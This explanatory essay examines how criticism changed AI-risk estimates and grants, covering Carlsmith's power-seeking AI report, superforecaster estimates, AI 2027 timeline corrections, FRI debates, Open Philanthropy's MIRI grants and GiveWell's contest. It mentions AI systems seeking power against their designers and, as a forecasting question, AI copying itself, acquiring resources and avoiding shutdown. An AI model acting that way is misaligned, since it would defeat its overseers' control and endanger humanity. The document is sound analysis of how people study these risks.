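In a report made public in April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

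Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviews, including one by Kokotajlo and one by Eli Lifland, who later worked together on *AI 2027*. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, did not want the comments made public.

In a standard questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers for rough probabilities because it considered them more useful than words such as "plausible". It told reviewers that Carlsmith would see their answers so that he could improve the next version. The answers show how far each reviewer's estimates were from Carlsmith's, but they are less useful for telling whether he changed his own. One reviewer suggested that serious misalignment might come from the way many AI systems interact, rather than from the training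 of any single one. Carlsmith replied that this was an important and useful point. He rejected the same reviewer's simpler definition of a dangerous system because it would have included systems that can produce plans but don't act on them. Both replies show that he engaged with the criticism, but not whether he revised his 5% estimate.

By May 2022, his estimate had risen above 10%, so his odds had at least doubled since publication. A note added to the report's abstract that month records the increase but gives no reason for it.

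The revision alone is weak evidence that the reviews had an effect, even though it is large and has a date. Most of the reviews could have influenced Carlsmith, since he had posted them in December 2021, five months before the note. The public reviews by Lifland and the philosopher Ben Levinstein came too late, as he added them in October 2022 and July 2023. The reviewers disagreed with him in both directions, with overall estimates from a minute fraction of 1% to more than 75%, so their comments as a group gave no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall. AI also advanced quickly during that year, and Carlsmith has since written an essay about whether he should have anticipated such a rise in his estimate.

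### Three totals from the same forecasters

In 2023 Carlsmith received a second round of criticism. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to give nearly the same questionnaire to 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The table shows their median estimate for each premise beside Carlsmith's original estimate.

| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Difference in odds |
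|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position | 65% | 80% | 2.2 times higher |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 2.3 times higher |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% | 2.1 times higher |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% | 5.6 times lower |
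| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 13 times lower |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 29 times lower |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% | 26 times lower |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 5.2 times lower |

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their stated total of 1%. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters consider an argument with two premises. The first gives them 90% and 10%, the second gives them 10% and 90%, and the third gives both 20%. Multiplying each forecaster's figures gives totals of 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

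The measured size of a revision depends on which of these totals is used. Carlsmith's original estimate would have fallen by a factor of 5 if he had adopted the superforecasters' stated total, and by a factor of 26 if he had multiplied their probabilities for the six premises. In a separate pair of questions, the same forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These answers imply a probability of at least 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premise probabilities, although the later deadline explains some of the difference.

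It is also unclear which estimate to measure a change from. When he presented the results, Carlsmith compared the superforecasters' estimates with the 5% in his original report, but he had already publicly raised his own estimate above 10%. A drop from there to 1% would have divided his odds by at least 11.

He moved much less than that, writing that he had updated somewhat but not heavily, for three reasons. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower. The last reason is fair, since a forecaster who expects disagreement should update little when it arrives. But "somewhat" could describe a fall from 12% to 11% or to 8%, and readers would need a second number to know which.

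The total can also stay the same when the premises change. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but were far less worried about the rest. If Carlsmith had accepted their 58% for the difficulty of building safe systems and also cut his figure for permanent disempowerment from 40% to 28%, his total would have stayed at about 5%. But a funder who shared those revised beliefs might well want a different research agenda, with more work on building safe systems.

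### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project solicited criticism of *AI 2027* in a general way. It had hundreds of people review the text before publication and offered bounties to anyone who found errors. The project says it advertised the bounties because it expected there to be some. The forecasters paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. Nobody assigned titotal the timelines model, though Lifland checked the critique for factual mistakes before it appeared. Both critics might have written their critiques without the offer.

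Johnson's suggestions had the larger measured effect. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists seven changes that Lifland made in May 2025, and he says Johnson suggested or inspired all of them. Together they moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler of the project's two models. That model extends a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The biggest change, which moved the median by 13 months, concerned diminishing returns. The original model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even though new ideas become harder to find.

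Lifland's list is unusually good evidence because it gives the size of each change separately. It comes with a warning that each figure, based on 5,000 simulated futures, could be off by a month or two. The seven effects add up to 21 months, although the median moved by 18.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published a much longer attack on June 19. Most of it predates the appearance of Lifland's updated model on the website on June 8, and titotal acknowledged that the update dealt with some of the objections. An observer who gave titotal credit for every objection that the forecasters eventually met would be counting some of Johnson's work twice.

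titotal found one bug after noticing that the model, when run backwards, absurdly implied that early AI systems had slowed AI research down. The forecasters thought that AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1 in early 2025, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to speed it up by a factor of 8.5. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two factors, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the calculation only to the gain from AI, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those gains is 0.87, so the speedup should have been 1.87 instead of 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by a further nine months.

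Lifland first replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, announcing the bounty but saying that titotal's points were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to add that he now thought they plausibly would. The edit is better evidence than the payment because it contradicts what he had written in the same paragraph, and he left both statements in place. But until the nine-month correction appeared, he had said only that their median might change.

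On another point, the critique may have moved the forecasters further from the critic's view. Their model assigned a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth in task length, with each doubling taking less time than the last. titotal thought this far too high. After working through the arguments, the forecasters conceded that their original reasoning was underdeveloped but concluded that the probability should have been higher than 45%. If the critique prompted that work, it had an effect that counting only revisions towards the critic's view would miss.

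Other effects of criticism don't show up in a median. titotal argued that the section of the second model built around RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, served no purpose. The forecasters largely agreed, attributed the problem to a lack of time, and left the section out of their next model. This change of method counts as a change to their research agenda, whichever way the forecast date moved.

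### Critics, new data and a new model

Forecasters adjust their models' results using their own judgment. In April 2025, Lifland's own median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, although his two models gave 2027 and 2028, partly because he suspected that the models contained mistakes. When critics find mistakes that a forecaster has already allowed for, the model's estimate should change more than the forecaster's own.

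The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) is a dated record of the forecasters' personal estimates. The table combines it with a later revision from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecast dates are medians for AGI.

| When | Who | Change | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly his colleagues' argument for one of the timelines models |
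| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to the end of 2029 | Mentioned after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to around 2030 | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | New AI models, new measurements and faster assumed progress |

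Only Lifland's two-year change of forecast in July is linked to the corrections, and they were one of two causes. The other, "downlift", apparently refers to METR's finding that month that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. If each cause accounts for half the change, the critics moved Lifland's forecast by a year. Kokotajlo's recorded reasons don't include the corrections.

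Other people's accounts of these changes are less reliable. In June 2025 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication, but the record shows that he had moved it two months before publication. Several newspapers later exaggerated the delay by comparing the year the forecasters had considered most likely, 2027, with their new medians. This was an easy mistake to make. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario was meant to show what the forecasters thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode for timelines.

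The new model, released in December 2025, predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than the old model did, when both used Lifland's central assumptions. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI speeding up its own development. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and treating the computing power needed for experiments as a separate limit added about one more. The remaining year came from revised parameters, including 0.6 years because measured progress on one benchmark had been slower than predicted.

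New data therefore explains about 12% of the five years. The critics' main corrections fall within the two years attributed to AI's effect on its own development, but so do some of the forecasters' own new choices. The critics' share is 40% if they get credit for both years and 15% if they get credit only for the nine months from the bug titotal found. Their share could fall outside this range, because the corrections had these effects in the old model and might have different ones in the new model, and because Johnson also prompted changes to the assumptions about computing power and staff.

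In May, Lifland thanked Johnson for suggesting or inspiring the correction for diminishing returns. The December explanation of the same flaw says that the forecasters "didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it", and does not mention Johnson at that point. Without Lifland's earlier list, a reader would probably conclude that the forecasters had found the problem themselves.

The forecasts then returned to earlier dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), from a forecasting company that had supplied the most cautious estimates for the original project, says that the scenario's forecasters drifted towards the company's position during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" early in 2026. They cited the performance of newly tested AI models and a faster trend in METR's measurements. But the April revision put new inputs into the December model and kept its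 corrections. With the old errors, the same data would have produced even earlier dates, so criticism can still affect a forecast that returns to where it started.

By mid-2026 the medians had moved slightly earlier again, though the method had changed more than the result. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied less on the trend in task length, partly because people disagreed strongly about whether that trend was superexponential and the answer greatly affected the forecast. It added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier, but so had others, and the update credits none of them for the switch.

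### Beliefs before and after an argument

Individual cases like these have no comparison group, and the people involved choose when to report a change. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people argue and recorded their probability estimates before and after.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of other teams. The institute offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

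The participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they may have spent too little time on AI to be persuaded. The institute addressed that possibility in a second study, published in 2024. In the spring of 2023, it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend several weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group were all experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

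The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% on a logarithmic scale of odds, where equal multiplications count as equal steps. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start, and still about 210 times as high after weeks of argument.

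The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would report that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

Both studies suggest that arguing, even at length and for good pay, seldom changes someone's overall estimate of AI risk very much. A large revision after a single essay is therefore unusual, and an organisation's report of one deserves a closer look. Most criticism, including good criticism, can be expected to leave the estimate unchanged. However, the participants are not typical. The institute recruited the second group because its members disagreed, and many of them had already heard the main arguments. A funder with less settled views might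 revise its estimate more.

Resistance to an argument doesn't show that the argument was wrong. In 2025 the institute checked some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance and the experts about 9%. Even after months of discussion, the superforecasters were further from the truth than the experts on that question, though this doesn't settle who is right about extinction.

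### Noise, wording and thresholds

Estimates change even when nobody has made an argument. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the description after looking more closely at his own numbers, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". In a larger example, Lifland's median for AGI went from around 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He says he forgets why he made either update, but guesses that the reasons included faster progress than he had expected and time spent among people with shorter timelines. Criticism may have caused part of that 15-year change, but nobody can now tell whether it did.

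Asking people the same question twice, some weeks apart and with no criticism in between, shows how much their estimates vary anyway. Suppose a funder's staff typically change their odds by a factor of 1.5 between two such answers. A rise from 5% to 7% after a critique multiplies the odds by 1.4 and could easily be noise. A rise from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds and would be harder to dismiss. If the staff know which answer would please the critic or their director, their estimate after the critique may also be biased.

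A probability estimate can change because the question was reworded, even if the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same. *AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder". The project's later updates focus on an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, which is a somewhat lower bar. In mid-2026 the forecasters also announced that they would now give dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as technology allows, with no government slowdown. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had already been making that assumption. Without any change of belief, someone who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, after allowing for a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should answer 50% under the new wording, which multiplies the odds by 1.5.

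In the Forecasting Research Institute's second study, the estimates depended heavily on the question. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including very low wellbeing and large falls in population, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Their odds differed by a factor of 1.6, compared with about 210 for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Anyone who compared an answer to one question with a later answer to the other would mistake the difference between the questions for a large change of mind.

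Even a real and well-measured revision may not change any decision. To illustrate the use of forecasts, the AI Futures Project describes someone who might sensibly enrol in law school despite a 10% chance of AGI arriving before graduation. Suppose that person would decide against enrolling only if the chance exceeded 40%. A critic who raises the person's estimate from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by almost four without changing the decision. Raising it from 38% to 42% would change the decision, although it multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

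Funders also have such thresholds but seldom publish them. The Future Fund announced in advance the probability thresholds on which its prizes depended. Most organisations release a new estimate without saying what figure would have led them to spend differently, so outsiders have to look at the spending itself.

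## Grants that grow, shrink or move

A grant record lists who received money, how much and when. It is usually better evidence than a statement of intent, because the funder has paid or promised the money. But grants change size for many reasons, and someone who searches the figures without a plan can find a change to match almost any critique.

### Working out a share

An observer should choose which funding category to check before looking at the figures. Suppose a funder has 20 categories, and each has a 10% chance of its funding halving in any year because grants are large and irregular. If the categories move independently, the chance that at least one halves is 88%. Someone who reads a critique and then searches for a category that shrank will usually find one, even if the critique had no effect.

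Irregular grants are common in AI safety. In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024.

The next step is to compute the category's share of spending before and after the critique, then repeat the calculation without money the funder had already promised. In this invented example, a critic argues that a funder spends too much on theoretical research.

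| | Year before the critique | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All spending | $100 million | $200 million |
| Spending on theory | $20 million | $30 million |
| Theory's share | 20% | 15% |
| Promised in earlier years, all categories | $20 million | $50 million |
| Promised in earlier years, theory | $4 million | $14 million |
| Theory's share of new decisions | 20% ($16 million of $80 million) | 11% ($16 million of $150 million) |

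Theory's share of spending fell from 20% to 15%, even though the amount spent on it rose by half. The funder could therefore truthfully tell the critic's opponents that it was giving theory more than ever. Theory's share of new decisions fell more sharply, by almost half, but total spending obscured much of this change because it included payments promised earlier. Even so, the funder may think as well of theory as it did before and have found better opportunities elsewhere.

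When a grant gets bigger, the funder's overall growth matters just as much. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, so a grantee whose funding doubled that year only kept pace with the category. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. If those figures were exactly $1 billion and 50%, AI safety's share rose from about 25% to 35%. Coefficient Giving says, without crediting any critic, that it is spending more because transformative AI may arrive sooner than expected and other donors may soon bring in a lot of new money.

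### The grant MIRI did not get

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, which was then working mainly on its "Agent Foundations" agenda, a mathematical study of how an ideal AI system would reason and make decisions. Few people were qualified to judge this work, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received four papers and one unpublished result. It commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the papers, and two of its four technical advisers also reviewed each one. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

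Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI.

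Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000 for one year. It declined to recommend $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It said it still recommended a grant because it might have misjudged the research, and because MIRI had been early to explain the problem of giving AI the right values, was drawing people into the field, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

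Funders seldom publish the size of a grant they decided not to make, but here that figure changes how one would interpret the grant they did make. MIRI (2016) announced the $500,000 as its largest grant to date. An outsider who knew only that, and that experts had just reviewed MIRI's work, would probably have concluded that the reviews were favorable.

The reviews' effect was probably smaller than the difference of $1 million a year, because Open Philanthropy had not settled on the larger grant. Suppose that before the reviews it had a 40% chance of choosing $1.5 million and a 60% chance of choosing $500,000. The expected grant was then $900,000, and the review process lowered it by $400,000. The eight outsiders' reviews explain only part of that reduction. The outsiders helped to judge how much progress MIRI had made, but the funder relied on its advisers and on Dewey to judge whether the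 agenda mattered. It also had its own complaints, such as MIRI's undiplomatic communication. If the outsiders' reviews accounted for a quarter of the reduction, they would have cost MIRI about $100,000 a year.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, answered the reviewers point by point. He agreed with "pretty much all" of one review that found little new in a paper. When another reviewer found problems in that paper's central proof, he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. He rejected the same reviewer's suggestion of a simpler standard algorithm because the paper already contained an example built to make that algorithm fail.

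Soares defended the agenda itself. He guessed that he and the advisers differed mainly over how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. The reviews improved a proof, but nothing in his replies suggests that they changed MIRI's direction. MIRI also started a second agenda that year, based on machine learning, but this was probably not a response to the reviews. MIRI had announced it in May, and Open Philanthropy mentioned it as a reason to hope that MIRI's research would improve.

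MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence of the research's quality, but they could still lead to a smaller grant.

### One favourable review

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant, it wrote that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and that it would probably reassess MIRI in depth after two. In 2017 it went further and recommended $3.75 million over three years.

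Open Philanthropy attributed this largely to two things. The first was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. No outside academic had reviewed this result the year before, when it was still unpublished, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. The new reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. The second was that Open Philanthropy had since made several more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

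The funder remained sceptical of MIRI's research after the favourable review because of the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it thought there was now a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

Because Open Philanthropy had published its intentions in 2016, an outsider can separate the renewal from the increase. The renewal is weak evidence that the review had an effect. If the chance of renewal was 95% with the review and 80% without it, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The increase is stronger evidence. The grant to MIRI rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. If a rise that large had a 40% chance with the review and a 10% chance without it, the ratio is 4.

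The extra $750,000 a year still has at least two causes. Open Philanthropy would have made its other grants, and worried less about the signal, even if nobody had reviewed logical induction. If the review and the reduced worry deserve equal credit, the review accounts for $375,000 a year, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight it gave each. The grant also depended on the size of MIRI's budget. MIRI noted in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the funder now aimed to cover about half of its budget, so a larger budget would have meant a larger grant.

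Dunja, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Open Philanthropy had made a grant more than seven times the size of the previous one but explained it in far less detail. Dunja thought a panel of experts should have made the assessment, and pointed out that the logical induction paper had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. When Dunja asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that its assessment rested largely on a reviewer's reasoning, but that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name.

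The reply fits the published explanation, so it slightly strengthens the case that the review affected the grant. But outsiders cannot check when the expert wrote it, what reservations it contained, or whether other experts of the same standing had read the paper and been unimpressed. Open Philanthropy also wrote only that it had "received" the review, so it is unclear whether it had asked for one. For 2016, by contrast, anyone can read the anonymised reviews of the three published papers and MIRI's replies.

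### Larger grants without a new verdict

MIRI's funding kept growing after 2017, although Open Philanthropy reported no further change in its view of the research. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020. Both times, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of the funder's staff and trusted outside advisers. Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget between several organisations, and the funder averaged the votes. The paper explains that the funder had struggled to decide how large such grants should be, and warns that other donors sometimes thought the funder's investigations were deeper than they were. A grant set by averaging votes has no single reason for its size. If a critique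 persuaded one of five members to cut a grantee's allocation by $1 million, the grant would shrink by $200,000 and the public explanation could stay the same.

The table shows how misleading it is to count each grant in the year it was awarded. The last column spreads the grants over the years they covered, assuming equal yearly payments, except for a late addition to the 2019 grant that MIRI is assumed to have received at once.

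| Year | Awarded | Spread over the years covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 2018 | $0 | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | $2.85 million |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | $4.91 million |
| 2021 | $0 | $3.85 million |

In the middle column, MIRI's support falls sharply in 2018, just after an expert had praised its work, while in the last column it stays level and then rises. MIRI (2020) put the average for 2020 and 2021 at $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. That is 3.5 times the yearly amount of the 2017 grant. But Open Philanthropy was already aiming to cover about half the budget, so most of the increase reflects MIRI's growth.

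A grant's reported amount depends on where and when someone looks. MIRI (2019) announced that year's grant as $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to it in November. For 2020, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists $6,243,750, 19% less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, and the other $1.46 million came from a separate donor, Ben Delo. Someone who compared one year's figure from Open Philanthropy's database with another year's from Good Ventures' could report a cut that never happened.

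The latest large gift came from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures. He gave $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), which presents it as his own donation. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI. The gift is not a reversal of the 2016 verdict, because the money now pays for different work.

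### Paying the critic

A funder can also respond to criticism by giving the critic money, as Open Philanthropy did when it awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute. Schukraft noted that Open Philanthropy had not funded the institute's tournament specifically, so the money was a reward for work already done.

The award is small compared with the institute's other grants from Open Philanthropy. It came to about 1% of the $6.3 million, three-year grant made in December 2022, which followed Open Philanthropy's October 2021 support for planning work by Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist. In February 2025 the funder recommended a further $10.08 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*. It has also given the institute $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts and $358,850 for forecasts about tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

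The institute's main support rose by 60%, from $2.1 million to $3.36 million a year. This does not necessarily show a growing commitment to a critic, because Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025 alone, and the institute's share of it may not have grown. The stated purpose of both main grants was to advance the science of forecasting, which a funder could want whether or not the tournament had made it doubt its beliefs about AI.

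Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety is a better test of whether it accepted the challenge. If it had adopted the tournament superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, it would have had less reason to favour AI safety over its other causes, and AI safety's share of its spending should have fallen. The share rose, so the tournament probably didn't have a large effect in the critics' direction, although the share might have risen even faster without it.

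The grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy was interested in criticism and thought the institute's research was worth funding. But a funder has reason to pay for better estimates if it doubts its own, and also if it is confident in them and wants to be seen listening. Showing that a priority changed would take further evidence, such as money taken from the criticised work or a decision document naming the finding that prompted a grant.

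Forecasting also shows why an observer should define a category by what the money pays for. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools told applicants that it would support fewer projects than planned. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30 but continues to make its most important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. A reader who tracked spending by fund name would see forecasting fall to zero and AI spending rise, even though some of the money had only been relabeled. The expert panel and the work on capability tests were under the AI heading even before the closure.

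Neither notice gives a reason for closing the fund, so critics of forecasting could claim credit for it. One of them, Marcus, welcomed the closure in a forum discussion, but he had kept his post in draft for three years and published it only after the closure. He also doubted that Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants would drop below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. Another commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, so a drop to $5 million would be a cut of about two thirds, though the closure suggests a complete withdrawal.

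### What outsiders can still check

Open Philanthropy used to explain most of its grants at least briefly. Under its earlier policy, communications staff drafted a description of each published grant "and why we made it", the responsible grantmaker approved the text, and the grantee could sometimes suggest corrections. These explanations were useful but polished. MIRI's staff, for instance, read the long account of the 2016 decision before it was published.

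Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the organisation produced summary pages for most grants only from 2012 to mid-2025. Each fund now has a database that lists the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months of the award. Some entries combine several similar grants, and the organisation leaves out a few grants where publication could endanger a grantee or undermine its work.

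An outsider can therefore still calculate shares, look for grants that ended, and compare the entries with grantees' own announcements. An outsider who saves a copy of the database before a critique appears can also spot later revisions. Coefficient Giving explains some of its largest grants in blog posts. It has said, for example, that it is giving Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years so that the group can roughly triple its capacity.

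Refusals are much harder to find. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, but grant databases don't list rejected proposals. If a critique persuades a grantmaker to reject an application, or to approve a third of the amount requested, the public record will show either no grant or an ordinary one. The 2016 MIRI decision would look like an ordinary grant today if Open Philanthropy had published only the $500,000 figure. A funder could show the effect of criticism by recording what it would have given without it, and GiveWell has tried to count the grants that criticism changed.

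## GiveWell's forecast and count of grants changed by criticism

GiveWell forecast in dollars how much one round of criticism would change its grants, counted the changes afterwards, and estimated how much of each change the criticism had caused. It funds global health programmes such as malaria nets and childhood vaccination, not AI research, but no AI safety organisation is known to have published as full an account of how criticism affected its spending.

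GiveWell's way of choosing grants makes it easier to count the grants changed by criticism. It estimates how much good a programme does per dollar, as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to poor people in cash. It then compares the estimate with a bar, which was about 10 times cash in 2025. If criticism lowers an estimate from 11 to 9, the programme falls below the bar, so it is clear which grant the criticism could change.

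### The Change Our Mind Contest

In September 2022 GiveWell invited the public to find mistakes in its existing cost-effectiveness estimates, offering a top prize of $20,000 and $500 each for up to 50 other entries that met the criteria (Arjmand, 2022, *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*). Entrants could not propose different programmes. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that wants to judge charities by people's own reports of their wellbeing, objected that GiveWell was asking people to check its working, not to change its mind. Arjmand replied that GiveWell was about to divide money among programmes it already supported, and that broader critiques would come too late to influence those decisions. The narrow scope made entries more likely to affect a grant that year, but it excluded the criticisms that might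 have led to the largest changes.

GiveWell received 49 entries to its Change Our Mind contest. One researcher read them all and logged 100 separate suggestions, recording for each whether GiveWell planned to do more work on it and how urgent that work was. The prizes totalled $119,500, including $20,000 for an earlier critique by the Happier Lives Institute that had helped inspire the contest. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) argues that a funder distributing tens of millions of dollars should pay well for even a fraction of a percent of improvement. The prizes equalled about 0.04% of the grants GiveWell later expected to make in 2024, so, leaving aside staff time, the contest could pay for itself even if it improved those grants only slightly.

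GiveWell expected the entries to shift some money between programmes, but probably not to change which charities it recommended. One of the two top entries, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, led it to expect a change of very roughly 5 to 10% in its water-treatment estimate. In the other, Noah Haber argued that a funder who ranks programmes by their estimated value will tend to favour the most uncertain ones, because some of them look good only by chance. GiveWell thought this argument might change how it handled uncertainty in general.

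### What became of the estimates

The critique that helped inspire the contest was about deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms. GiveWell's model assumed that treated children would earn slightly more for 40 years and that this benefit would not decline. The Happier Lives Institute found that in the main study the benefit shrank by about 12% a year, which would cut the total benefit by 60%. GiveWell expected to lower its own estimate by 10 to 30%. It calculated that if it had made this change in 2019, it would have given $2 million to $8 million less to deworming since then, out of $55 million. GiveWell had already given that money, so the figure estimates only what earlier criticism might have changed.

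In 2023, GiveWell lowered its deworming estimate by 10%, the bottom of the expected range, and Cohen credited the Happier Lives Institute in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. The study had measured incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. The benefit was worth 0.115 on GiveWell's scale if the three results were noisy measurements of one constant effect, and 0.093, or 19% less, if they showed a real decline. Cohen gave each interpretation a weight of 50%, which roughly halved the 19% reduction, and called that weight highly subjective. The Happier Lives Institute also changed its position by accepting GiveWell's higher starting value for the benefit, which reduced its own proposed cut from 60–70% to 10–30%.

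GiveWell could not yet say how the correction would affect its deworming grants. Its estimates for different deworming programmes ranged from below zero to 38 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and cutting an estimate by 10% can change the decision only for a programme just above GiveWell's funding bar. The critique therefore led to a corrected estimate but is not known to have changed any grant.

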